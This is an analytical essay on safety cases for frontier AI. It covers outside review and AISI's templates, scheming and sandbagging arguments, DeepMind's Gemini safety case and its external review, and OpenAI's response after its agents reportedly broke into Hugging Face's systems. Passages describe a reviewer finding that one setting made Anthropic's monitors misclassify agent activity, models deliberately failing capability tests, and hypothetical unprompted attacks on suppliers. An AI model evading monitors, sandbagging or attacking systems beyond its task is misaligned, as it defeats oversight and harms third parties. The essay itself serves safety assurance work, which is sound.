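In the least demanding version of the proposal, an accounting firm would read documents such as organisation charts and published policies, the company would announce that a review had taken place, and no finding would delay a release. Homewood and colleagues call this version "minimalist" and offer stronger ones, but a company could adopt it and truthfully say it had undergone independent review.

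### Reviewers inside the company

The Centre's researchers have since asked for much more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which Centre staff co-wrote, calls for outside auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information. In April 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reported on an outside review of a published safety case. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) then proposed placing evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to that of employees doing the same kind of work. Markus Anderljung, another of Buhl's co-authors, also worked on this paper.

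A trial in March 2026 supports independent review. One person from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one, changing a single setting caused Anthropic's software to misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR said the flaw would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A reviewer who only read a safety case would probably have missed it, just as someone reading the Nimrod's safety case would have missed the gaps in the duct's insulation.

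A second assessment was less complete. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they delegated substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues want future assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information from a report but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Serious concerns would go to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body if the company failed to deal with them. These recommendations are much stronger than those of 2024, when outside review was a long-term goal. They concern a company's practices more than the argument in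 a safety case, but they would let whoever reviews that argument check it against the facts.

One option the paper discusses would undo much of this. To ease companies' worries about their reputations, the paper says, contracts could include exit clauses that let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. A company that received a damaging report could use the clause to suppress it, and the public would see mostly favourable ones. If developers need a right to withdraw, the evaluators should at least be free to say when a developer has used it.

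Some outside review is becoming compulsory. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations, and Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. Embedded assessments are still voluntary, though the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host them. Developers can also still refuse some outside testing. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

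## The UK AI Security Institute's safety case templates

In August 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a programme to draft safety arguments for reviewers to test. AISI thought nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than those of the time, so it planned "sketches" instead. Each sketch is based on guesses about the details of one safety method and the evidence for it, which gives critics something specific to challenge. AISI also works on looser "templates", which developers can fill in for their own systems.

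AISI took its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence. The announcement does not mention any accidents, or Haddon-Cave, Leveson, Hopkins, Kelly or Habli, whose work has done much to explain how safety cases succeed or fail.

Even so, AISI adopted an idea close to Leveson's. It wanted developers to include the results of searches for evidence that a system is unsafe, by red teams and by people looking for "countercases". It added that finding nothing is reassuring only if the developer can show that the searchers were capable and had a good incentive to succeed. This would be an argument change by the test set out earlier, because it adds a claim about the search, but AISI does not present it as a lesson from an accident. The Ministry of Defence could not have supported such a claim for the Nimrod, because the aircraft's independent adviser had not read the reports.

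### From the top claim to the test results

In November 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published the most detailed document, *Safety case template for frontier AI*. It sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks, which is the claim that a model lacks the skills to raise cyber risk to an unacceptable level, even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues think developers already rely on this argument when treating capability tests as evidence of safety, and wanted to make its steps visible.

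The example concerns a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, who wants to break into critical infrastructure such as a water supply. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. The developer gives the model capture-the-flag exercises as a stand-in for a real attack. In these exercises, the solver proves success by finding a string hidden in a practice system.

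The table follows the example from top to bottom and uses the template's numbering. An "x" marks a claim that a list is complete or that a choice is adequate.

| Claim | Support | Where a Nimrod-type failure could enter |
|---|---|---|
| C1.1: the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Claims about conventional attacks (C2.1) and novel attacks (C2.2) | An attack belongs to neither category |
| C2.1: conventional attacks pose no unacceptable risk | A list of "risk models", each with an attacker, a method and a target | The authors leave out a method that governments keep secret |
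| C3.1: the model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level | Low scores at finding weaknesses (C4.1) and exploiting them (C4.2) | The model multiplies attacks without improving the attacker's skill |
| C4.x: the exercises and pass marks are adequate | Experiments with people and experts' estimates | Testers choose exercises that the model does badly |
| C6.x: the test set-ups cover the danger | Expert advice and outside checks | Nobody tests the model inside the kind of agent an attacker would build |
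| C7.x: the tests brought out the model's full ability | Records of the testers' efforts, extra training and independent review | The model fails on purpose, or attackers have better training data |

Goemans and colleagues word the top claim without a number because nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI. One of them, Buhl, had co-written the sample safety case with the one-in-ten-million limit a month earlier. The new wording more accurately reflects what capability tests can show, but it leaves reviewers to decide what "unacceptable" means.

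The template also treats every claim as either true or false, which can hide how quickly doubt accumulates. If a conclusion requires ten independent claims to be true, and the developer is 95% confident in each, it should be only about 60% confident (0.95¹⁰) that all ten are true. Goemans and colleagues suggest that later researchers assign probabilities to the claims and carry them through the argument to its conclusion.

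### Attacks that belong to neither category

The cyber argument first divides attacks into conventional and novel, and this division leaves a gap. Goemans and colleagues add a claim, C2.x, that the two categories together cover every attack that matters. They call this logically true, since they treat the two categories as opposites, and give no evidence for it. But they define a conventional attack as one whose techniques are "well-understood and currently observed", and a novel attack as one that uses "currently unknown methods". A technique that researchers have described but no attacker has used fits neither definition, because it is known but has not been observed in use.

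The Nimrod's blow-off valve was a hazard of this kind. It did not appear in the safety case, even though records showed that fuel had escaped from it before. Goemans and colleagues could repair the definition by counting every attack that is not conventional as "novel". C2.x would then be true, but C2.2, the claim about novel attacks, would have to cover more attacks.

The template requires evidence for only some of its other lists. A developer must justify its choice of risk models (C3.x) and test set-ups (C6.x) with evidence such as outside validation. But the template assumes without evidence that the lists of what makes an exercise a good stand-in (C5.x) and of why a test might understate the model's ability (C8.x) are complete. Goemans and colleagues say that uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

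The templates also let the developer concentrate on the "easiest" risk models, on the grounds that a model unable to help with simple attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This works if the same tasks are easy for AI systems and people. But a model might fail a beginner's exercise and still be very good at one slow part of an expert's work, such as searching through millions of lines of code.

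The template's definition of "uplift" leaves a further gap because it covers only help that raises an attacker to a higher level of skill. Someone who makes ten attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, can expect one success every five years. If a model lets the same person make a thousand attempts a year with the same chance of success, the expected number of successes rises to 20 a year, but this is not uplift under the template's definition. Goemans and colleagues recognise the problem and leave it to further research.

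### Objections left open

Goemans and colleagues mark defeaters on the diagram and give remedies for several of them. One defeater is that testers may have a commercial incentive to choose exercises the model does badly on, and the remedy is outside validation. This is close to Leveson's worry that safety case authors choose evidence to suit their conclusion. The template includes the concern in the argument itself, so a reader can ask how the developer dealt with it.

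Other defeaters remain unresolved. Harm from a novel attack might spread faster than the developer can respond (D2.1), and developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a profitable model (D2.2). The extra training that testers use to draw out hidden abilities might also fail. Goemans and colleagues say a full safety case should explain how the developer deals with each of these defeaters.

A template can reasonably leave defeaters open, as can a working hazard log. But a company could repeat the Nimrod officials' mistake by filling in the template's test results and copying its defeaters without answering them. A reviewer should then refuse to accept the claim they challenge, or restrict the release until the company answers them.

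A defeater that has been answered still needs checking, because a remedy that handles one problem may fail when two occur together. Goemans and colleagues propose a cautious pass mark both for the possibility that others are keeping better techniques for using the model to themselves and for the possibility that hostile states have better data for training it. Suppose the developer sets its pass mark 20 points below the dangerous score, and each problem could add 15 points to an attacker's result. The margin is enough for either problem alone, but an attacker with both advantages could exceed the dangerous score by 10 points.

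### The claim about novel attacks

Feakins and colleagues criticise C2.2, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, because no argument links it to its evidence. The evidence is a plan to monitor for new kinds of attack, a policy for revising the safety case if monitoring finds any, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

Omitting the argument does not by itself break the rules of the notation, since Adelard lets authors leave it out where the approach is straightforward. But the approach here is not straightforward, because evidence that a company would respond to an attack does not show that its model poses no risk of one. The missing argument would be something like "the developer will notice any novel attack and stop it before the harm becomes unacceptable."

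Writing that sentence down shows how much the evidence has to establish. If the developer would regard ten disabled hospitals as unacceptable, and a new kind of attack disables two a day, the developer must notice the attack, decide what to do and act within five days. Even if the monitoring plan, revision policy and emergency procedure all look excellent on paper, the company could still take two weeks. The two open defeaters, about speed and willingness to act, challenge this unwritten argument. The York criticism is therefore about more than notation, although Goemans and colleagues had already identified the weaknesses.

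C2.2 also fits poorly in an inability argument, which is supposed to hold without safeguards, because monitoring and emergency withdrawal are safeguards. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively withdraw a model that anyone can download. The cyber template therefore combines an inability argument for known attacks with a promise to respond to unknown ones. Goemans and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to the criticism.

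### What the template cites

Goemans and colleagues cite three works by Kelly, one for the definition of a safety case and two for notation. They cite Habli once, as co-author of a paper with Kaas, for the advice that claims about AI safety should be clear, relevant and adequately supported. They do not cite Haddon-Cave, Leveson, Hopkins or Kelly's article on the seven traps.

Goemans and colleagues cite two other references, *Has the safety case failed?* and *Software certification: Is there a case against safety cases?*, only to show that the offshore and software industries use safety cases. Both titles raise doubts about the whole method, but the sentence that cites them doesn't mention any.

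Goemans and colleagues refer to Leveson's work once, without naming her. They suggest STPA, her hazard analysis method, as one way to show that a full safety case covers all the major kinds of risk. They leave that part of the argument outside the template, so STPA does not affect the cyber argument. Someone applying it there would probably have asked how the emergency procedure could come too late and who would have to give the order.

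The template therefore contains no accident lessons, not even in the "cited only" category. It still includes some of the right protections, such as evidence for the list of risk models and independent review of the tests. These may have come from general safety engineering. Goemans and colleagues say that earlier templates by Robin Bloomfield and co-authors, written mainly for autonomous vehicles, influenced the structure of their template.

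### Sketches for scheming and debate

An inability argument depends on tests, and a sufficiently capable model might try to mislead its testers. In the same month, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, considered how a developer could argue against harm from "scheming", in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They divide the risk into three factors:

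P(harm from scheming) = P(the system can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(it causes an unacceptable outcome, if it does).

A developer can argue that the first factor is low because the system lacks the necessary reasoning or awareness of its situation. It can argue that the third is low because the system could not do serious harm, or because safeguards would stop it. Balesni and colleagues use arguments about the second factor only as support, since they think the science of alignment is too immature to be the basis of the main argument.

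If the three estimates were 50%, 10% and 2%, the overall risk would be 0.1%. But the third estimate is for a system that is already scheming, which has a reason to deliberately fail tests of its dangerous abilities. If the 2% came from such tests and the true figure was 20%, the overall risk would be 1%. Balesni and colleagues put this kind of deception first in their list of threats, and warn that numerical estimates made with current methods would very likely be unreliable. The formula still helps show which evidence must be reliable even if the model is trying to deceive the people collecting it.

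They also point out that a scheming system could cause harm before its release, for example by sabotaging safety research or corrupting its successor's training data. They therefore want the safety case to cover training, testing and use inside the company, whereas the cyber template supports only the decision to deploy. This wider scope matches the lesson that safety arguments should cover a system's whole life, but they base it on the threat of scheming rather than on an accident.

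*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a system could be honest. In debate, a training method that Geoffrey Irving and two co-authors proposed in 2018, AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides which is right. The sketch depends on four claims: that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that the setting it is used in can tolerate some mistakes.

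*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) explains that AISI's alignment team uses safety cases to break broad claims into smaller problems that researchers can work on in parallel, with proofs and experiments. An unsupported claim is useful in a research plan because researchers can work on it next, but it is a reason not to release a model. Anyone who adapts a sketch for a real system needs to recognise this change in purpose.

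AI researchers increasingly cite one another for the basics of safety cases. Balesni and colleagues take their description of a safety case from Clymer and colleagues and from the cyber template. They cite a 2009 paper by Hawkins and Kelly on software safety arguments, but nothing with Haddon-Cave, Leveson, Hopkins or Habli as first author. The debate sketch cites AISI's announcement, the cyber template, and the earlier papers by Clymer and Buhl. Those earlier papers cite the Nimrod review, but the cyber template does not.

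### Safety cases inside a company

In February 2025, AISI turned from how to write a safety case to how a company might use one. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, describes a process in which the writer sends the case to a red team. The red team either rejects it with feedback or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. The red team can therefore stop a weak case before it reaches the decision-maker, a power the Nimrod's adviser either lacked or did not use. A company could use an outside red team, but the post does not require it.

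Both this post and the one that accompanied the cyber template cite the review by Sujan, Habli and colleagues to show that many industries have adopted safety cases. Neither post mentions the review's finding that these industries did so without empirical evidence that safety cases are effective.

One suggested use of a safety case is to help a company's response team decide whether existing safeguards are enough when someone publishes a jailbreak. Consulting the case written at release would save time if it had considered similar jailbreaks. But a successful jailbreak may also be evidence that the case was wrong, and a team that used the case to dismiss it would repeat the railway's failure before Ladbroke Grove. The team should first ask which of the case's claims the jailbreak contradicts.

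### Organisational culture

In *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), the fuller paper behind that post, Hilton and colleagues argue that safety cases can help show decision-makers that AI systems are safe, and can support the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made around a 2024 summit in Seoul. Feakins and colleagues say that the paper draws on established safety case authors, but object that it implies arguments about organisational and training culture matter only for "low-capability systems". They argue that a more capable and opaque system may need a safe organisation around it even more.

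There seems to be no published answer to this objection, but AISI's earlier statements suggest a partial one. In August 2024, AISI was planning for advanced models and expected safety cases to include evidence about organisation within the AI company. Its *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, the post that accompanied the cyber template, says that a full safety case for a current system would also argue that the company has an appropriate safety culture and properly trained staff. AISI did not say in either statement that culture stops mattering as models improve.

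The view that Feakins and colleagues attribute to Hilton and colleagues has a sensible version. Evidence that a careful company built a model may be almost enough if the model can do little harm, but nobody should accept the company's good habits in place of technical evidence if the model could cause a catastrophe. Culture is therefore insufficient for advanced systems, but still relevant to them.

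The Nimrod review supports the York side. Safety had stopped being the top priority, and people assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. This affected the technical evidence itself, because people who expected a reassuring answer did not check the dry bay. An AI company's capability tests depend on its staff in the same way. Testers have to keep trying to draw out dangerous abilities when the release date is close, and somebody has to report a result that would delay the release.

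This lesson applies to the cyber template's defeater about reluctance to withdraw a profitable model, which is an objection about leadership. The developer could answer it with an argument change, adding a claim that named managers will withdraw the model when the emergency procedure requires it. The evidence might include timed drills, records of earlier decisions that cost the company money, and proof that those managers' pay does not depend on the release.

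Goemans and colleagues mention audits of the company's governance as indirect evidence that the testers did their work properly. Such audits can cover incentives and responsibilities, but the template uses them to support a claim about testing, not about whether managers would withdraw the model.

### When a model outgrows the template

When AISI published the cyber template, it warned that confidence in an inability argument should fall as a model's results approach the danger threshold. Small errors in the tests or the threshold then matter more, as does the possibility that the model is hiding its abilities. For more capable systems, AISI expected developers to need other arguments, such as evidence that safeguards prevent misuse.

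Suppose testers switch off a model's safeguards and give it an ordinary task in a simulated network. In 5% of runs, the model goes outside the task and breaks into a supplier's computers unprompted. The chance of at least one attack in ten independent runs is then 40%, so a model that is usually harmless may still be dangerous to anyone who runs it often.

An inability argument has to hold without safeguards, so the developer could not credibly use one to claim that this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Switching the safeguards back on might make the model safe enough to release, but the developer would then have to argue that the safeguards work.

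The example also shows that the template's list of cyber risk models omits attacks by autonomous systems, since every model on it begins with a human attacker. Goemans and colleagues called such attacks speculative and left them to future research. They do name loss of control as a separate kind of risk for a full safety case, which might cover these attacks under that heading. But if different teams write the cyber and loss-of-control parts, each may assume that the other has covered them.

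The model could also cause harm before it is deployed. If the simulated network had an unnoticed connection to the internet, the model could attack a real company during the test. A developer therefore needs to show that its tests are safe to run before using their results to argue that the model is safe to release.

The template can still work for weaker models, and parts of it are useful for stronger ones. A developer relying on safeguards still has to test what the model can do without them and justify its list of attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, is closer to what a stronger model needs because it combines experts' judgements about threats with capability tests and red-team attacks on the safeguards. However, AISI pointed out in 2024 that an argument from misuse safeguards also has to show that the system is not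 capable enough to cause harm intentionally. Unrequested attacks like those in the example would make that claim hard to defend too, so the developer would have to show what stops the model from attacking without being asked.

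## Assurance 2.0 and safety cases written by AI developers

The cyber template leaves several objections for developers to answer later. Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby devised for safety-critical systems, requires developers to refute every such objection, or "defeater", or openly accept it as a remaining risk before they finish a safety case. Their paper *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) recommended the method for frontier AI at a conference that AISI held in California. Other researchers have since used the method to estimate confidence in part of the cyber template and to review a safety case from Google DeepMind.

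### Rules for each step

Assurance 2.0 uses the CAE notation but allows only five kinds of argument step. An author can make a vague claim precise, split a claim into parts, replace a claim with a similar one that is easier to check, calculate one value from others, or support a claim directly with evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby want the claims below each step to guarantee the claim above it. This usually requires a "side-claim", which states the condition under which the step works. In the safety case for the office assistant M, the side-claim would be that email and direct connections are the only ways out of the network.

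Authors also have to explain what their evidence is worth. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For a claim C and evidence E, one of the measures they give is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)],

which is zero when the evidence is equally likely either way.

Asking this question would have shown that the Nimrod's flying record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Suppose an uncontrolled fire hazard would destroy one aircraft in the fleet every 50 years on average. The chance of 30 years without such a loss would be about 55% (e^−0.6), compared with nearly 100% if the hazard were under control. The clean record is therefore less than twice as likely for a safe aircraft as for a dangerous one. Someone who started at even odds should end up about 65% confident that the aircraft is safe, which doesn't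 justify assuming that the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers in assurance. Besides defeaters and this way of weighing evidence, they recommend counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. They consider the argument finished only when it is "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. Authors can keep answered defeaters on file so that later reviewers can see which doubts have already been considered.

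### One claim and its defeater

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the cyber template's claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues later criticised this claim because no argument connected it to its evidence. Barrett and colleagues had written a hypothetical argument for it, part of which is that the developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days.

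Three smaller claims support the seven-day limit, one each about the developer's monitoring, its revision of the safety case, and its emergency procedure. A side-claim adds that these activities follow one another without delay. If they took three, two and two days, the total would be seven. A two-day wait for a board meeting before the emergency procedure would make it nine, even though all three smaller claims would still be true.

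The evidence for the emergency procedure is a successful test, and another side-claim is that the test was representative of real conditions. Barrett and colleagues then introduce a defeater, which is evidence that staff will not follow the procedure under pressure. This undermines the side-claim but not the test result. Without the side-claim, a successful test is weak evidence of how the procedure would work in an emergency in which withdrawing the model would cost the company money.

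Barrett and colleagues say that the defeaters in their example leave its argument incomplete. A developer could resolve this one in several ways:

- **Refute it.** The company runs unannounced drills during busy periods, in which managers have to withdraw a model that customers are using. If they do so in time, the drills are evidence against the defeater.
- **Change the system.** The model goes offline automatically after a serious alert unless two named people stop it. The developer then has to rewrite the claim and consider new defeaters, such as an attacker who sets off false alerts.
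- **Accept the risk.** A named executive records that the company might fail to withdraw the model in time, and explains why that is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to eliminate all but negligible remaining risks, so this would be hard to justify for a dangerous model.

Under these rules, officials could not have accepted the Nimrod safety case with 40% of its hazards open. The false statement about fire suppression might still have gone unchallenged, because a defeater can't be addressed until somebody thinks of it. Barrett and colleagues therefore want the search for defeaters to include outside "safety-case red-teamers", whose explicit job is to find flaws.

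### The accidents behind the method

Bloomfield and Rushby take their main accident lesson from aviation. They claim that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves, which were usually wrong because of a mistake in analysing the hazards or describing the system's environment. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single sensor failing.

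Bloomfield and Rushby give no source for their sweeping claim about all modern aircraft. The 737 example supports the narrower point that software can meet its specification and still cause a crash, as Leveson argues. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from this record that AI safety needs to give explicit attention to hazard analysis and to checking the requirements against the hazards. This is an argument change by the test set out earlier, because a developer who follows the advice has to add claims about both.

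Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that a safety case should treat the distribution of updates as part of an AI system, rather than assess the model alone. In a parenthesis, they cite the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike distributed in July 2024, which crashed Windows computers around the world. They also draw on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which the parts of a complex system affect one another so quickly and unexpectedly that small failures grow into disasters. Recovery measures should therefore loosen the connections between parts without adding new ones.

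They cite neither Haddon-Cave nor Leveson, and they give no accident as the reason for using defeaters, the part of Assurance 2.0 that would have been most useful to the Nimrod team. To support their call for scepticism, they quote the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought the virtue of a logical proof was that it suggests doubts.

### Estimating confidence

Goemans and colleagues had suggested that later researchers carry probabilities through the cyber template to its conclusion. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a seven-component fragment of the template. They worried that outsiders could not reproduce one expert's subjective estimates, so they adapted the Delphi method, using language models instead of experts. In the Delphi method, members of a panel give separate estimates and revise them after seeing the others' reasoning.

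Barrett and colleagues combined the probabilities in two ways. The "product" method multiplies them, which assumes that they are independent. The "sum of doubts" method adds up the doubt about each component and subtracts the total from 100%. If every component has the same probability *p* and the developer wants to be 95% confident in the whole fragment, the two methods require

*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 99.3%, and

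7(1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 99.3%.

An argument with 70 components would need about 99.9% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues suspect developers would find that level very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future.

They point out that these figures apply to an argument in which every component has to be true. A claim supported by several different arguments might be less doubtful. Two independent arguments that each have a 10% chance of being wrong would both be wrong only 1% of the time. But if both relied on the same tests, and there were a 4% chance that the model had deliberately failed them, the chance of both being wrong would be at least 4%.

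The inputs are also uncertain. Language models make it easier to repeat an estimate and read the reasoning behind it, but a panel of models trained on similar text may all make the same mistake. Barrett and colleagues report that of 19 safety practitioners in an earlier interview study, 13 had a negative view of numerical confidence methods and one had a positive view. Graydon and Holloway had found that such methods sometimes gave implausible results, and that their supporters usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them. Even Bloomfield and Rushby say the absolute values from their method have little significance and recommend using them for comparisons.

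A board should therefore not treat the 95% as a measurement. The numbers are more useful for deciding what to work on next. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking defeaters by how much they would reduce confidence, how badly they would damage the logic, how likely they are to be right, and how much effort they would take to resolve.

Confidence in a claim is also different from the risk stated in the claim. Suppose a developer claims that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is one in 10,000 and is 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the risk is one in 100. The overall risk is then

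0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006,

or six times the claimed figure, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A very low limit such as Buhl and colleagues' one in ten million would make this effect far larger. Anyone who states such a limit therefore also needs to state how confident they are in the argument for it.

### DeepMind's safety case for Gemini

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming while employees used it inside the company. Their argument had two premises:

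- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both "stealth" as good as that of the most capable humans and basic "situational awareness". Stealth is the ability to get around human oversight without being noticed. Situational awareness is a model's understanding of itself and its surroundings.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, according to tests of its behaviour on stand-in tasks.

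If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Stephen Barrett, Francisco Javier Campos Zabala, Bloomfield and four others tried to find out whether they are. The reviewers expected a company writing its own safety case to be prone to confirmation bias and to have conflicted incentives, since AI developers are under intense commercial pressure to release products. They did not show that either had distorted DeepMind's argument, and they attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

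Six people spent about one day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's safety case. Each first read it alone to avoid groupthink. They then checked its logic, read the literature it cited, and made their own list of ways the model could cause harm. They also drew a diagram of the whole system with eleven components, including the people who assign tasks, the software that gives the model its tools, and the monitors. DeepMind's tests covered only one of the eleven, the language model itself.

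Citing Leveson, the reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They wrote three counter-cases, so their review is a practical example of something close to the adversarial risk case that Clymer and colleagues proposed. The main difference is that no regulator or board was going to weigh the two sides and decide.

### Severe harm without stealth

The reviewers' most important new objection is to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are unusually good at hiding what they do, and that the same was true of an AI system under similar oversight. The safety case described the support for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with an intuitive analogy.

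They then looked for counterexamples among real accidents. CrowdStrike's faulty update disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and may have cost the United Kingdom alone more than a billion dollars. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, one change went through a trusted channel and the ordinary controls failed to stop it, even though nobody had to hide anything.

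Knight Capital is a weaker example than the reviewers suggest, because it does not meet their own definition of severe harm, which is a loss above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike does meet it and contradicts DeepMind's claim about people as worded. DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate sabotage, which other employees might notice more easily than an honest mistake. The outage still shows that a saboteur might need to get only one harmful change accepted, which may take much less skill than staying hidden for months.

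This is the clearest case so far in the AI work of an accident changing an argument. The reviewers used an accident to test a premise, and the accident is their main evidence against it. They also used Leveson's advice to change the review process and recommended the kind of control diagram that her method, STPA, relies on. Like Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier paper, the review does not cite Haddon-Cave.

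### What was left of the safety case

The other objections concern the tests, the definitions and the company developing the model. The table lists the main parts of DeepMind's argument and what the reviewers thought it could still support.

| DeepMind's claim | Reviewers' objection | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness | CrowdStrike is a counterexample on stealth, and the cited literature does not establish a minimum level of awareness | Both abilities matter for safety, but nobody has shown that both are necessary |
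| The model lacks top human-level stealth | The tests may not represent real use | Moderate support on the tasks tested, weak support for real use |
| The model lacks basic situational awareness | The tests cover a narrow set of behaviours, and tools or memory could add to what the model knows | Moderate support for those behaviours, weak support for real use |
| The model could not cause severe harm in its deployment | The case defines neither "severe harm" nor the deployment | Not enough to justify a decision to deploy |

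In the last row, "internal deployment" could mean use by DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain software that billions of people use. The reviewers also could not tell whether the argument covered only scheming or also harm from mistakes and misuse of the model.

DeepMind had not ruled out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The reviewers doubted that behavioural tests could ever be enough for such a critical decision when nobody understands the model's inner workings. They also wanted evidence about the company's processes and organisation, as aviation and nuclear regulators do. They thought this evidence was necessary precisely when a system could cause severe harm, which supports the York side of the earlier dispute over organisational culture.

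They also described a danger that doesn't require scheming, in which employees hand over more and more safety work to AI systems that have performed well, check it less, and gradually lose the understanding they would need to notice a problem. The RAF came to accept fuel leaks on the Nimrod in a similar way, over years in which nothing terrible happened.

The safety case could also go out of date quickly. DeepMind expected it to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months, but did not specify a measurable sign that it had expired. The company also had good commercial reasons to improve planning and other abilities that make stealth easier.

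The reviewers had limited contact with DeepMind. The company clarified what its top claim meant before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had intentionally made the top claim broader than the surrounding text, because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. That explains the wording but creates another problem, because DeepMind presented its argument as an inability argument, and an argument that depends on oversight is partly a control argument.

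In some respects the review was harder on DeepMind than the evidence justified. The reviewers held the safety case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they were unsure whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. Some of the documents they found missing, such as a fuller hazard analysis, may exist inside the company. They acknowledged that DeepMind had been unusually open about its reasoning and had published its tests, which made the review possible.

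The review is better evidence for outside scrutiny than for Assurance 2.0. The team noticed many of the concerns when it first read the safety case, before the structured analysis, and its more experienced members found them more easily. The two people who weighed the evidence with confirmation theory found the exercise valuable but said its outputs were not directly useful. Bloomfield, who co-created the method, also co-wrote the review, and no second team reviewed the same safety case using a different method.

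### Anthropic's sketches and risk reports

Roger Grosse's 2024 sketches for Anthropic use AISI's definition of a safety case, which repeats the Ministry of Defence's wording from 2007. The wording predates the Nimrod review by two years, so it does not reflect anything the ministry learned from the accident.

Grosse's sketches outline an argument without the detailed measurements and procedures of a full safety case, which he thought could easily run to hundreds of pages. Haddon-Cave had asked for succinct documents. A technical case for an advanced AI model may need that length, but the people who decide whether to release the model also need something they can understand. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a short "sentencing statement", in which evaluators explain why they consider the system safe and under what conditions.

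Grosse also hoped a safety case would put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues' results suggest this would be difficult, given what even seven components required.

Anthropic has since published risk reports about the danger of sabotage by its models. METR reviewed a pilot report in October 2025 and one on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. *Lessons from External Review* describes this as the work closest to its own, though its own reviewers had little contact with the company they were reviewing. The name "risk report" and the use of outside reviewers both match lessons from the Nimrod, but this does not show that Anthropic took either from there.

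### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI made large changes to how it trains models after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, the company attributed the added urgency to the attack and to early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability.

The second reason makes it harder to say what the attack changed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) already required safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability, and also during the development of a model with "Critical" capability. Some of the stricter controls on Astra would therefore have been required even if Hugging Face had not been attacked.

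According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for doing well.) OpenAI also isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network restrictions and extended its monitoring. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

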